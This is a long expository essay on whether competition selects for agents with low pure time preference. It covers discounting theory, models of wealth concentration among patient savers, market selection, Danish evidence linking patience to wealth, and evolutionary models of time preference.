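# Long-run selection for patient agents, and how to judge whether it would be an improvement

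## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

Time preference is how strongly someone favours having good things sooner rather than later. People differ in it, and economists have long suspected that these differences help explain who becomes rich. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the subject to John Rae, a Scottish economist who asked in 1834 why some nations were wealthier than others. Rae answered that nations differ in their "effective desire of accumulation", a psychological trait that determines how much a society saves. More recent writers have extended the idea from nations to agents of every kind (families, firms, foundations, machines) and from decades to millennia.

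They claim that agents that discount the future least save and invest the most, so these agents' share of wealth and influence keeps growing as long as competition continues. Agents with almost no time preference may therefore dominate the far future.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the claim in *Why might the future be good?* (2013): "What natural selection selects for is patience". The economist Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post *Long Views Are Coming*, expects competition to favour whoever can care about the distant future and plan for it. The newest version, Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argues that after full automation nearly everything will end up with the already wealthy people who save most, unless governments tax capital heavily. This argument requires only that they save a lot, for whatever reason, which is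 a weaker condition than patience.

If the forecast is right, one verdict is that the change would correct a mistake. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures as smaller than we should. If impatience is such a defect, a world run by agents without it would judge the future more accurately. A related charge is that impatience is unfair to whoever lives later. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on how donors should spread their giving over time, quotes the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called pure time preference "ethically indefensible". The essay agrees that donors probably should not count future beings for less.

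The rival verdict is that the change would be a loss. Rae thought that a pleasure within reach rouses "all the faculties" and gives a person a lively sense of the enjoyment on offer, and listed this among the obstacles to saving. Someone else might think this feeling is part of what makes life worth living, and might regard a future full of agents that never feel it as worse, however much they owned.

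### Time preference, curvature and the discount rate

Most of the vocabulary comes from a model that the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In the model a person ranks plans by adding up the well-being of each year, after shrinking each year's figure according to how far off it is:

U = u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …, where β = 1/(1 + ρ)

Here c is consumption in a given year and u(c) is the well-being the person gets from it. **Pure time preference**, ρ, is the yearly rate at which she gives less weight to well-being merely because it comes later. The **discount factor**, β, is the weight she puts on next year's well-being relative to this year's. A ρ of 3% gives a β of about 0.97.

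A three-point gap in the rate of time preference has a large effect over a century because it compounds. At 3% a year, a unit of well-being a century away counts for about a twentieth of a unit today. At 1% it counts for a little over a third, and at 0.1% for nine tenths. Over a thousand years, even a rate of 0.1% reduces the weight to 0.37. So how close to zero the rate must be to count as "almost no" time preference depends on how far ahead one looks.

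Patience means a low ρ. **Time neutrality** is the limiting case, in which ρ is zero, β is one, and well-being counts equally whenever it occurs. Philosophers call the opposite of patience near bias, which means preferring a smaller good to a larger one because the smaller one comes sooner.

Frederick and colleagues recount that Samuelson disavowed any link between utility in his model and welfare, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest. That so many textbooks use a positive ρ is therefore no evidence that it is reasonable.

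Even time-neutral people care about when they consume, because an extra unit is worth more to them when they have less. A meal, for example, is worth more when they are hungry than when they are full. **Curvature**, η = −cu″(c)/u′(c), measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. When η is 0, an extra unit is worth the same to rich and poor. When η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next unit, and when η is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter.

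These pieces combine in the Ramsey equation, which organises much of the debate that Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys:

r = ρ + ηg

The term g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, and r is the discount rate on goods, the return an investment must earn to make up for the consumption given up today.

The equation comes from a trade of one unit of consumption now for 1 + r units next year. The loss in utility today is u′(c₀), and the discounted gain next year is β(1 + r)u′(c₁). If consumption grows at rate g and curvature is constant, u′(c₁) = (1 + g)^(−η)u′(c₀). Setting the loss equal to the gain gives 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η, which is very nearly 1 + ρ + ηg for small rates.

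If ρ = 1%, η = 2 and g = 2%, then r = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5%, and the agent wants about 105 next year for 100 given up now. One of those five percentage points comes from impatience. The other four arise because next year's 105 will go to someone slightly better off, who needs it less. If the agent were time-neutral (ρ = 0), r would fall to 4%, which is still well above zero. According to Greaves, a 2005 French government report recommended this combination for effects less than 30 years away. A low r also doesn't prove patience, because lowering η from 2 to 1 while keeping ρ at 1% reduces r to 3% without changing how the agent regards time.

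People often mistake a difference in discount rates for a difference in patience. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much the world should spend now to limit climate change, and Greaves traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% and 5%. By her figures, Stern's ρ was 0.1% and Nordhaus's was 1%, so patience accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 points between them. The rest comes from curvature and expected growth.

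### Four other reasons to take the money now

Suppose someone is offered 100 now or 110 in a year and takes the 100. Experimenters usually infer a discount rate directly from such a choice, which here would be at least 10% a year. Pure time preference could explain the choice, since at a ρ of 12% the later 110 is worth only about 98 today. But a person with a ρ of zero could make the same choice for any of four reasons.

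She may expect to be richer. If her consumption will grow by 6% over the year and her η is 2, each unit next year is worth about 11% less to her than a unit now, and the 110 is again worth about 98. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, likewise separates the ethical argument for pure time preference from the argument that uses time as a stand-in for growth and the falling value of extra consumption. The economist Irving Fisher isolated pure time preference by looking at how a person trades this year against next when she consumes the same amount in both. Someone who expects to consume less next year, but is otherwise like our chooser, might well wait for the 110.

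She may doubt that the 110 will reach her. A one-in-ten chance of dying, or of the payer defaulting, reduces its expected value to 99, and the break-even risk is about 9%. Collins, in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, gives the chance of death as one reason why discounting makes sense for evolved creatures. Risk is also very hard to keep out of experiments. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group 100 florins at once or 110 in a month, and 82% took the smaller sum. A second group faced the same choice with only a 50% chance of payment on either date, and the share fell to 39%. Halving both chances should not change a purely impatient person's choice, so the drop suggests that much of the appeal of immediate payment was its certainty.

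Agents that plan over centuries face such risks too. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* distinguishes pure time preference from the risks that money becomes useless, that someone seizes it, or that its later managers abandon the founder's aims. The essay cites a very tentative figure of 0.5% a year for the last two risks combined in long-lived institutions. A time-neutral foundation facing that risk would give a benefit a century away about 0.6 times the weight of the same benefit today, as if it were slightly impatient. Without that risk, the foundation would save more, even though its values hadn't changed.

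**Present bias** is extra weight on the immediate moment that makes an agent reverse its own earlier plans. Suppose someone counts anything later than today at 0.88 of its value, however much later it comes. Offered 100 now or 110 in a year, she takes the 100, because the 110 is worth only 97 to her. Offered 100 in five years or 110 in six, she chooses to wait for the 110, because the 0.88 applies to both. After five years, she will switch to the 100 if she can. Someone with a constant ρ of 12% would take the earlier sum both times and never reverse. Frederick and colleagues describe present bias over days, noting that people who prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow may also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

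When the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be worth the same to them as $15 now, the median answers implied yearly discount rates of 345% over a month, 120% over a year and 19% over ten years. Such results are commonly explained by present bias, but two findings cast doubt on that explanation. Frederick and colleagues found no further decline in discount rates across the studies with horizons longer than a year. Daniel Read has shown that people discount more in total when an experimenter splits a period into shorter intervals, which could produce some of the same data.

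Finally, the later money may belong to somebody else. If the 100 is hers and the 110 would go to an heir or successor, whose well-being she gives nine tenths of the weight of her own, she counts the 110 as 99. This discount does not depend on time, since she would discount a payment to the same person today by just as much. Greaves reports a similar argument about whole societies, associated with the economist Kenneth Arrow, that a generation is permitted to favour itself as people are permitted to favour friends and family. Critics reply that a permission to favour oneself does not make anyone else's well-being less valuable.

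The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a person's later selves to other people. A person's hopes, plans and ideals change over the years, and Parfit thought it could not be irrational to care less about a later self who shares fewer of them. On this view the discount should depend on how much connection is lost rather than how much time passes, so an agent whose aims never changed would not have this reason to discount. Frederick looked for this link in ordinary people and found no relation between their discount rates for money and how similar they felt to themselves five years before or after. It would be a mistake to rely on that result, because discount rates for money also reflect all the other influences described here.

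People can also have reasons to take money early that have nothing to do with time preference. If a bank pays 12%, even a perfectly time-neutral person should take the 100, since it will grow to 112. High inflation is another reason to take it. Published estimates of the discount rate run from below zero to infinity, and Frederick and colleagues suspect that with proper controls many choices would imply much lower rates of time preference, possibly zero. If they are right, nobody yet knows how much pure time preference people have, or therefore how far the agents in the forecast would differ from us in this respect.

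### What a judge has to settle

The order of the questions matters, because each takes for granted some answer to the ones before it.

1. Does selection for patience occur? This asks under what conditions the agents with the lowest ρ end up with most of the wealth, or with most of the descendants.
2. Does it reach future agents? A result about savers in a model, or about parents and children, may or may not carry over to institutions and machines in the far future.
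3. What trait does it favour? The same saving could come from time neutrality, from self-control, or from valuing wealth for its own sake.
4. Whose reflection counts? The judges could be present people or the agents that selection produces, in either case under idealized reflection, meaning with full information, clear thinking and enough time to consider.
5. What would that reflection say? The judges might see the fading of impatience as the correction of a mistake, or as the loss of something worth keeping.

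## When do the most patient savers end up with the wealth?

The idea that patient savers end up with the wealth goes back to the last page of Ramsey (1928), *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. Ramsey imagined families that last for ever, do a fixed amount of work and discount future well-being at a constant rate, ρ, which differs between families. A family whose ρ is below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves, and its spending rises year after year. A family whose ρ is above the interest rate spends its capital and then borrows for as long as anyone will lend. Ramsey assumed that some finite income buys all the enjoyment a person could have, which he called bliss, and that a much smaller income is the least anyone can live on. A family's spending stops changing only when it reaches one of these two limits, so society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident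 at the subsistence level".

The thrifty class can be large because it includes every family whose ρ is below the interest rate, not just the most patient one. Less patient families can catch up because a family that reaches bliss, where it has all the income it can enjoy, has no motive to save more.

The conclusion also requires families to care about their heirs as they care about themselves. Ramsey considered a society where nobody does. Everyone starts work with no capital and spends all their savings on an annuity before dying. Patient people still save more when young, but they leave nothing to the next generation, so their advantage compounds only within their lifetime and society does not split into two classes.

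### Why only one household can keep its capital

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, gave the conjecture its standard form. His model has a fixed number of households that live for ever, cannot borrow and always want more consumption. Each supplies labour and has its own β. Firms hire the labour and rent the capital, and the return on capital falls as capital grows. Becker looked for a steady state, in which wages, the return on capital and every household's consumption stay constant.

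Take a household that owns some capital and is wondering whether to save one more unit. This is the trade behind the Ramsey equation, but in a steady state consumption is the same in both years, so u′(c) cancels and curvature drops out with it. What remains is a comparison between β(1 + r) and one, where r is the return after wear and tear. If β(1 + r) is above one, the household gains by saving more, so its consumption will grow and the state isn't steady. If it is below one, the household gains by selling capital and consuming the proceeds. It will hold a constant amount of capital only if

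β(1 + r) = 1, which is the same as r = ρ.

All households face the same r, so households with different β cannot all satisfy this equation. Suppose three households have a ρ of 1%, 3% and 5%, and the return is 3%. The middle household is content with what it has. But 100 saved today becomes 103 next year, which the most patient household values at about 102 today, so it keeps saving. This adds to the capital stock and lowers the return until the return reaches 1%. The most patient household then values 101 next year at 100 today and keeps what it has. The 3% household values that 101 at 98 and the 5% household values it at 96, so both sell. Once they have sold everything, they would like to borrow but are not allowed to, so they live on their wages from then on.

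The impatient households in Becker's steady state own no capital, but they can still consume because they earn wages. If a hundred households work equally and labour earns two thirds of total income, the ninety-nine impatient ones receive about 66% of total income every year, though full automation would end those wages. They also gain something from the owner's patience, because the lower the ρ of the most patient household, the more capital the economy holds in the steady state, which raises wages. Becker's steady state will therefore alarm a reader who worries about who controls the capital, but may be tolerable to one who worries about living standards.

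The impatient do much worse if they can borrow. Bewley (1980), in *An Integration of Equilibrium Theory and Turnpike Theory*, studied an economy in which households may borrow against everything they will ever earn, so an impatient household can spend its future wages as well as its capital. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), consumption changes each year by the factor β(1 + r). At a return of 1%, a household with a ρ of 3% therefore consumes about 2% less every year. It consumes heavily at first, half as much after 35 years, and about a hundredth as much after 230, while a growing share of its wages goes to its creditors. In Bewley's model, everyone except the most patient consumes nothing after some finite date. With logarithmic utility, consumption only approaches zero, because marginal utility rises without limit as consumption falls.

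The household agreed to all of these loans, and given how much it valued the present over the future, the early spending was worth the later poverty. Its great-grandchildren, who have to repay the loans, might disagree. The theorem treats all the generations as one household with one set of preferences, so it leaves out this conflict.

### Does the economy ever get there?

Becker's argument describes a resting point, and an economy that starts somewhere else might never reach it. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) reviews what economists found about how Becker's model evolves over discrete periods. Becker and Foias proved in 1987 that every household except the most patient must run out of capital infinitely many times. This result allows them to rebuild some capital in between, and Michael Stern constructed an example in which the impatient households do so indefinitely, so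 their capital never converges to zero. In a later example by Becker and colleagues, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

In a model with separate periods, the capital stock can swing up and down instead of settling. Even an impatient household then has a reason to save when the return on capital is about to be high or wages are about to fall.

Mitra and Sorger used Ramsey's original formulation, in which time is continuous, and kept Becker's ban on borrowing. They proved that in every equilibrium there is a date after which the most patient household owns all the capital. The return, wages and everyone's consumption then converge to Becker's steady state. The equilibrium path is also efficient, in the sense that no other plan could raise total consumption at some dates without lowering it at others. Others have obtained convergence while keeping time divided into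 separate periods. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* mentions one version, by Borissov, in which employers pay wages in advance.

Stern's example gives little reason to doubt a forecast about centuries, because it disappears when people can adjust their saving at any moment. There is more reason to doubt the other assumptions behind Mitra and Sorger's proof. They assume that households foresee all future wages and returns perfectly, that the number of households never changes, and that each household keeps the same ρ for ever.

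### How long it would take

The theorem implies that the most patient savers eventually end up with the wealth, but not how soon. Suppose two savers live entirely off their investments, earn the same constant return and have logarithmic utility, with ρ of 1% and 3%. Blume and Easley (2008) show in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that such a saver consumes a fraction 1 − β of her wealth each year and invests the rest, whatever the return. Her wealth therefore grows by a factor of β(1 + r) a year. The return cancels when we compare the two savers, so the patient saver's wealth relative to the other's grows by a factor of 1.03/1.01, or about 2% a year.

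If the patient saver starts with 1% of their combined wealth, the ratio between them is 1 to 99, and it must grow 99-fold before she holds half. That takes

t = ln 99 / 0.02 ≈ 230 years.

After another 230 years she holds 99%. Changing the starting point matters much less than changing the gap in patience:

| Rates of time preference | Years to reach half, starting with 1% | Years to reach half, starting with a millionth |
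|---|---|---|
| 1% against 3% | 230 | 690 |
| 0.1% against 1% | 510 | 1,540 |
| 0.1% against 0.2% | 4,600 | 13,800 |

An agent that starts with almost nothing can thus overtake everyone within a few centuries if the others are clearly less patient. But selection among agents that are already very patient is extremely slow. Competition might remove agents with a ρ of 3% within the span of recorded history and still leave a mixture of agents with 0.1% and 0.2% for thousands of years. The saving rule also gives a strange result when ρ is exactly zero, because 1 − β is then zero too and a saver following the rule would never consume anything.

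A saver's wealth can grow while her share of total wealth shrinks. At a return of 5%, the wealth of the less patient saver in the first row grows more than eightyfold over 230 years, even though the more patient saver catches up with her in that time. At a return of 2%, the less patient saver's wealth shrinks by about 1% a year, but her share falls just as fast as it does at 5%.

The calculation assumes that the gap in patience lasts for eight or nine generations, if the savers are families, and that both savers keep earning the same return. A tax of 2% a year on only the patient saver's fortune would cancel her advantage, and so would an equal yearly loss to theft or bad management.

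### Patience against accuracy

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what will happen. In practice, savers disagree about the future and bet on their opinions, so a patient saver can lose her money to someone with better judgement.

Economists had long defended the assumption that firms and investors behave rationally by appealing to something like natural selection. Milton Friedman, for instance, argued in 1953 that businesses which fail to maximise profits lose resources to those that do. **Market selection** is the shift of wealth over time toward agents whose preferences and beliefs make their wealth grow fastest. A trader **survives** if her share of total consumption does not shrink to zero in the long run, and otherwise she vanishes. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives when markets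 are complete, which means that traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible outcome.

For events that repeat independently, like coin flips, their rule takes a simple form. Each trader has a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability that the trader gives it. The sum measures the error in her beliefs, and is zero when they are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any trader with a lower index than someone else vanishes.

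The proof starts from a fact about traders who have made every exchange that benefits both sides. For each trader, multiply βᵗ, the probability she gave to everything that has happened so far, and her u′(c). The ratio of this product to any other trader's is fixed. Suppose that Ann's index is higher than Bob's. As the years pass, the product of Bob's first two factors shrinks faster than Ann's, so his u′(c) must grow without limit relative to hers. Ann's u′(c) cannot approach zero, because total resources have a ceiling and so does her consumption. Bob's u′(c) must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if his consumption falls toward zero.

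Now let Ann and Bob bet once a year on a fair coin. Bob is the more patient, with a β of 0.99, but he believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann has a β of 0.98 and knows that the coin is fair. Bob's error is

½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

Bob's index is ln 0.99 − 0.020, or about −0.030, while Ann's is ln 0.98, or about −0.020, so Ann survives and Bob vanishes. Bob's greater patience raises his index by about 0.010 a year relative to Ann's, but his mistake lowers it by 0.020.

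Suppose Bob has logarithmic utility. Of every 100 he invests, he then puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails. At fair prices, heads turns his 100 into 120 and tails turns it into 80, so one head and one tail leave him with 96. He loses about 2% per flip on average, and his extra saving makes up only half of that. He would break even if he put the chance of heads at about 57%, and at 55% he would end up with the wealth.

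So patience prevails only among savers whose judgement is roughly equally good, and a fairly modest mistake offsets a percentage point of ρ. This matters less where people get steady feedback, because Blume and Easley found that markets favour traders who learn the truth over traders who don't. If Bob counted the flips and revised his belief, he would lose some money early on, but his error would fade and his patience would then determine who ended up with the wealth. Mistakes that nobody has the chance to correct are more dangerous to a patient investor. For example, she may not discover that she has misjudged the odds of a rare catastrophe until it ruins her.

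Selection also works only among the traders who are in the market. If all of them have wrong beliefs, the least wrong can end up with the wealth, and if none of them has a ρ below 2%, selection alone will never produce one who does. In *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared selection among firms to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Anyone who predicts that agents with almost no time preference will end up with the wealth therefore needs a reason to think that such agents exist, or that something will create them.

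### Where the result fails

The proof relied on a ceiling on total resources. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions hold if resources grow slowly enough but may fail if they grow too fast. Without a ceiling, Ann's consumption can rise forever and her u′(c) can fall toward zero, so Bob's u′(c) need not rise. The curvature of u then partly determines who wins. Long-run forecasters usually expect a great deal of growth, so they cannot assume that the theorem applies.

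Incomplete markets cause a different problem. Suppose some investors are wildly optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. In a complete market, a trader with accurate beliefs could profit by taking the other side of their bet. If no such bet is for sale, she sees only high prices and poor future returns, and may sensibly consume more now. Blume and Easley describe cases in which accurate traders save so little that they vanish, while the optimists survive because they overestimate returns and save eagerly. The optimists need not be more patient, in the sense of having a lower ρ. Accurate traders with logarithmic utility are safer because they don't save less when returns are poor, and the economist Alvaro Sandroni has pointed out that selection favours them even in incomplete markets.

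A lack of insurance also keeps impatient people from running their wealth down to nothing, because someone who might lose her job and cannot insure against it will hold some savings however impatient she is. Becker's households know exactly what they will earn, so they don't need savings for this purpose.

Newcomers can change the outcome too. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models a population that grows through the arrival of new agents. These agents live forever but start with no wealth, and existing agents ignore them when making plans. Under some restrictions on production and utility, Bouché and Pakhnin proved that the economy has a single steady state in per-person terms. In that state, either only the most patient agents own capital, as in Becker's model, or less patient agents own some too.

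Becker's condition helps explain why. A patient newcomer will build a fortune from nothing only if the return is above her ρ. If the return is also above the ρ of someone less patient, that person saves as well. Bouché and Pakhnin also found that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the concentrated form to the mixed one. A government could therefore prevent the extreme result, perhaps unintentionally.

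In families, the heirs are the likeliest obstacle. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, gave every person the same yearly chance d of dying. The heir receives the whole fortune but draws a new β at random. With a constant net return r, a person builds up wealth if

β ≥ 1 / ((1 + r)(1 − d))

and runs it down otherwise. At a return of 5% and a 2% chance of death, the dividing line is about 0.972. Everyone above it accumulates, so saving is no longer the privilege of a single most patient household. Someone with a very high β may grow rich enough to retire and live off investments, and then die and leave everything to a spendthrift. The distribution of wealth settles down with many owners.

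In a rough calculation, a saver with a 2% chance of dying each year lives another 50 years on average. In the example of the two savers, the patient saver's relative wealth grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time, but it must grow by a factor of 99 to go from 1% of the total to half. If the next owner's patience is unrelated to the previous owner's, the compounding stops well before wealth has grown that much. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether patience passes down with the money. Families can try to teach patience, and institutions can write it into their rules. Neither method has to work perfectly for selection to favour the lines in which it works best.

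Becoming rich might itself make people less patient. *Optimal growth with many consumers* (Lucas and Stokey, 1984) assumes that it does. Instead of a fixed β, each agent has a weight on the future that falls as her prospects improve, a property known as increasing impatience. Suppose, to simplify, that Ann's ρ is 1% plus half a percentage point for every million she owns, while Bob's is 2% plus the same increment. If the return is 3%, Ann stops accumulating at four million and Bob at two. Ann is richer because she is more patient at any given level of wealth, but Bob keeps his two million for good.

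Andolfatto and Redekop object that people who have accumulated wealth do not tend to accumulate less as they grow richer. If they are right, assuming that impatience rises with wealth is a poor way to avoid Becker's result, at least for human savers. They also do not accept unmodified Becker-style models, since many people who own some wealth are not especially patient. That is why they turned to mortality and changing heirs.

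### Patience and wealth in Denmark

These models all imply that patient people should be richer than otherwise similar people, and this implication can be checked. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) invited 27,613 Danes who were born between 1973 and 1983 and had lived in Copenhagen at age seven to an online experiment in February 2015. The 3,620 who completed it made choices about real money. In the central task, each person had ten blocks of 100 points to receive in 8 weeks and could postpone any number of them to 16 weeks in return for interest. Interest for the extra 8 weeks ranged from 5% to 25%, or 32% to 145% a year. The researchers measured patience as the average share of blocks a person postponed across five such choices, then linked the answers to Danish tax records on wealth.

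The researchers split the subjects into three equal groups by patience. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution for their age than the least patient third. The gap was 7 to 8 percentiles between the most and least educated thirds, and about 15 between the thirds with the wealthiest and least wealthy parents. People in the most patient third owned on average 215,000 kroner (about $33,000) more than those in the least patient third, a difference of roughly half the median person's wealth.

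Patient people might be richer for reasons other than saving, such as staying longer in school and earning more. Epper and colleagues therefore added 70 controls, including education, income, school grades and parental wealth, and about three quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained. Patience mattered little among people with hardly any liquid savings, and nearly three times as much as average at the 95th percentile of wealth. This fits Becker's picture, in which people who have run out of wealth and cannot borrow all own nothing, whatever their ρ.

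Wealth may also make people patient, since people with savings can more easily wait for money. To test this, the researchers used data on 2,548 Danes born between 1952 and 1955 who had answered a survey question about time discounting when they were 18 to 21. Those whose answers suggested more patience were richer three decades later. The question was a crude measure of patience, but their later wealth can hardly have caused their answers.

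These results are good evidence that patience, as the experiment measures it, goes with saving and wealth within a lifetime, but much weaker evidence about the differences in patience that the long-run theorems depend on. The researchers estimated average discount rates of 39% to 51% a year from these choices, far too high to be pure time preference alone. The task also could not detect small differences among the most patient subjects. Nineteen percent of the subjects postponed every block in all five choices, and that group could include one person with a ρ of zero and another with a ρ of 20%. The savers in the 230-year example would probably have given identical answers.

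The steady gap of 6 to 7 percentiles doesn't show selection under way either. Selection would increase the patient group's share of total wealth, but that share could grow, shrink or stay the same while the difference in rank stayed constant. Parental wealth predicted a person's rank about twice as well as patience did. Some of those parents may have been rich because they or their own parents were patient. But selection among families requires children to inherit the patience along with the money, and wealth ranks from a single generation can't show whether they do.

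## What discount rate does reproduction favour?

Patience can also spread through reproduction, if patient agents leave more descendants than impatient ones, but this process need not favour the same discount rate as selection by saving. In Becker's economy, whatever a household consumes reduces its future share of the capital, so more patience always helps. Having a child early differs from consuming early because the child can soon have children of its own. A creature that delays reproduction to have more offspring later may therefore leave fewer descendants than one that starts at once. Selection by reproduction favours a particular rate of exchange between earlier and later offspring, and a creature can be too patient as well as too impatient.

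### A factor of two per generation

The anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out such a rate for humans. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considers a mother who can use some resources now or invest them for her newborn daughter. The daughter will receive the proceeds a generation later, when she is as old as her mother is now. If she is also as well off, an extra unit will do as much for her reproduction then as it would do for her mother's today. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying any rare gene that her mother carries. A gene that makes mothers invest will therefore spread only if the daughter receives more than twice what the mother gives up. The break-even rate is

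e^(iT) = 2, or i = ln 2 / T,

where i is the yearly rate and T is the length of a generation. Rogers took a T of 28.9 years from Taiwanese records of 1906, which gives 0.693/28.9, or 2.4% a year. A grandchild shares a quarter of the genes and benefits two generations later, which works out at the same yearly rate.

When a population grows, each new birth is a smaller share of the gene pool, so Rogers added the growth rate to this figure. He set that term to zero because human numbers barely grew during most of prehistory. He concluded that long-term real interest rates should be about 2% a year, which agrees reasonably well with observation. Hanson has used the same factor of two per generation to explain why institutions neglect the distant future.

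The halving applies only when someone else gets the benefit. A mother who is 29 now will be 58 when the investment pays off, and more resources will not help her to have more children then, but her daughter will be 29. *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment* (Robson and Szentes, 2008) traces the advantage of the gift to the daughter's longer remaining reproductive life. If the mother stayed as fertile at 58 as she was at 29, the halving would not apply, because she would do better to keep the proceeds: she carries all of her own genes, and her daughter carries only half of them. Rogers's argument therefore depends mainly on ageing, which gives the mother a reason to pass resources on. Shared genes only determine how large the discount is once she has that reason.

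Ageing also makes later benefits to oneself worth less. Using fertility records from nineteenth-century Utah, Rogers calculated that a woman of 20 should value help with surviving at 40 about half as much as the same help now. Her discount rate would average 3.2% a year over the whole period, but 5.9% over the first five years. He predicted that young adults would discount faster than older adults. The evidence is mixed. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, note that recent meta-analyses found no sizable effect of age. But in their own study of 596 people choosing between hypothetical rewards, discounting fell with age among those aged 35 and over.

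Robson and Szentes do not accept the 2% figure. By the same reasoning, a mother of 20 with a newborn daughter should require ln 2/20, or 3.5% a year, and a mother of 30 should require 2.3%. No single interest rate can leave both mothers indifferent. Robson and Szentes construct an example in which mothers make no gifts of this kind, so the interest rate depends on other transfers. They point out that Rogers left out the chance that the daughter dies before the proceeds arrive. They agree that relatedness affects how much parents invest, but no particular interest rate follows from it.

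### Mortality plus population growth

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, start from a simpler creature, which reproduces alone and gives its offspring nothing. It breeds at age one, survives to age two with probability p, breeds again and dies. It has a fixed stock of resources I, uses x of it at age one and keeps the rest for age two. Resources yield offspring according to a function u with diminishing returns, and the offspring inherit the parent's choice of x. If the population multiplies by λ each period, then

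λ = u(x) + p·u(I − x)/λ.

The first term counts the offspring of one-year-old parents. The second counts those of two-year-old parents, who are fewer because some have died and because their generation was smaller by a factor of λ to begin with. Selection favours the x that makes λ largest, and at that point

u′(x) = (p/λ)·u′(I − x).

This is the same trade as the one behind the Ramsey equation, with p/λ in place of β and u counting offspring instead of well-being. For small rates, the creature should discount later offspring at its mortality rate plus the population's growth rate. It should discount for mortality because it may not live to have them, and for growth because an offspring born today will have become λ offspring by the next period, and so counts as much as λ born then. With mortality of 2% a year and growth of 1%, the favoured rate is about 3%.

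For our ancestors the growth term was close to zero. Robson and colleagues cite mortality among hunter-gatherers of about 1% a year at age 10 and 4% at age 60, which they think is too low to explain the time preference measured in experiments. Robson and Samuelson (2008) offer a way to narrow this gap in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*. Selection favours a discount rate equal to mortality plus growth if each individual's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, but a higher rate if whole populations have good and bad years together, for example because of famines.

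Robson and colleagues also tested Rogers's idea that sexual reproduction is a source of impatience. In their fuller model, each adult divides its resources between its own survival and that of its newborns. With sex, a newborn has only an even chance of inheriting a parent's rule for dividing resources, so selection leads parents to spend less on newborns and more on themselves. Next year's newborns are also only half related to the parent, so relatedness cancels when a parent compares resources this year with resources next year, and it doesn't directly affect the discount rate. But adults who spend more on themselves live longer, and lower mortality means a lower discount rate.

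They proved that sex lowers the pure rate of time preference if the sexual and asexual populations have both stopped growing. The proof assumes that the sexual population, being smaller and less crowded, has proportionally better adult survival. The effect on how adults trade resources between years is less certain, because the value of extra resources to newborns might change in the opposite direction.

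So agents that reproduce by copying will not necessarily be more patient than we are. Rogers noted that his ln 2 disappears if offspring are genetic replicas, which makes a parent more willing to invest in its child. But Robson and colleagues compared a parent's own resources at two dates, and in that comparison an asexual parent may well be less patient than a sexual one.

### Crop yields and long-term orientation

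Some historical evidence suggests that patience spreads where waiting is rewarded. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, argue that before industrialisation people with more food raised more children. Patient farmers would have had more food, and so more children, where the land gave a high return on planting.

In their model a person either lives off the land as it is, with income R₀ in both halves of working life, or plants crops and gets 1 at first and R₁ later. Planting is worthwhile for anyone whose β exceeds

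ln R₀ / (ln R₁ − ln R₀).

If R₀ is 2 and R₁ is 8, the threshold is 0.5. The number of children is proportional to income in later life, so planters have four times as many as the others. If R₁ rises to 16, the threshold falls to 1/3 and planters have eight times as many. Children inherit their parents' time preference, and experiencing a good harvest makes planters even more patient. Nobody in this model can have children early, so waiting for the harvest does not reduce the number of children they have. This helps to explain why patience does so much better here than in the model of the creature that breeds twice.

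To test the theory, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories per hectare each part of the world could have produced with rain-fed farming and few inputs. They used potential yields because actual yields might reflect how patient the farmers already were. They measured patience with the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's country-level index of Long-Term Orientation. Countries with potential yields one standard deviation higher scored about half a standard deviation higher on the index, after controls for geography, continent and the date when farming began.

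Patient people might simply have moved to fertile land, so Galor and Özak used the exchange of crops between the Old and New Worlds after 1500, which raised potential yields much more in some places than in others. Places that gained more became more long-term oriented, even after adjusting for migration between countries. In a further test, they compared children of immigrants living in the same country. Those whose parents came from places with higher yields were more long-term oriented, although they had grown up elsewhere. Parental origin also predicted how much they saved and whether they smoked.

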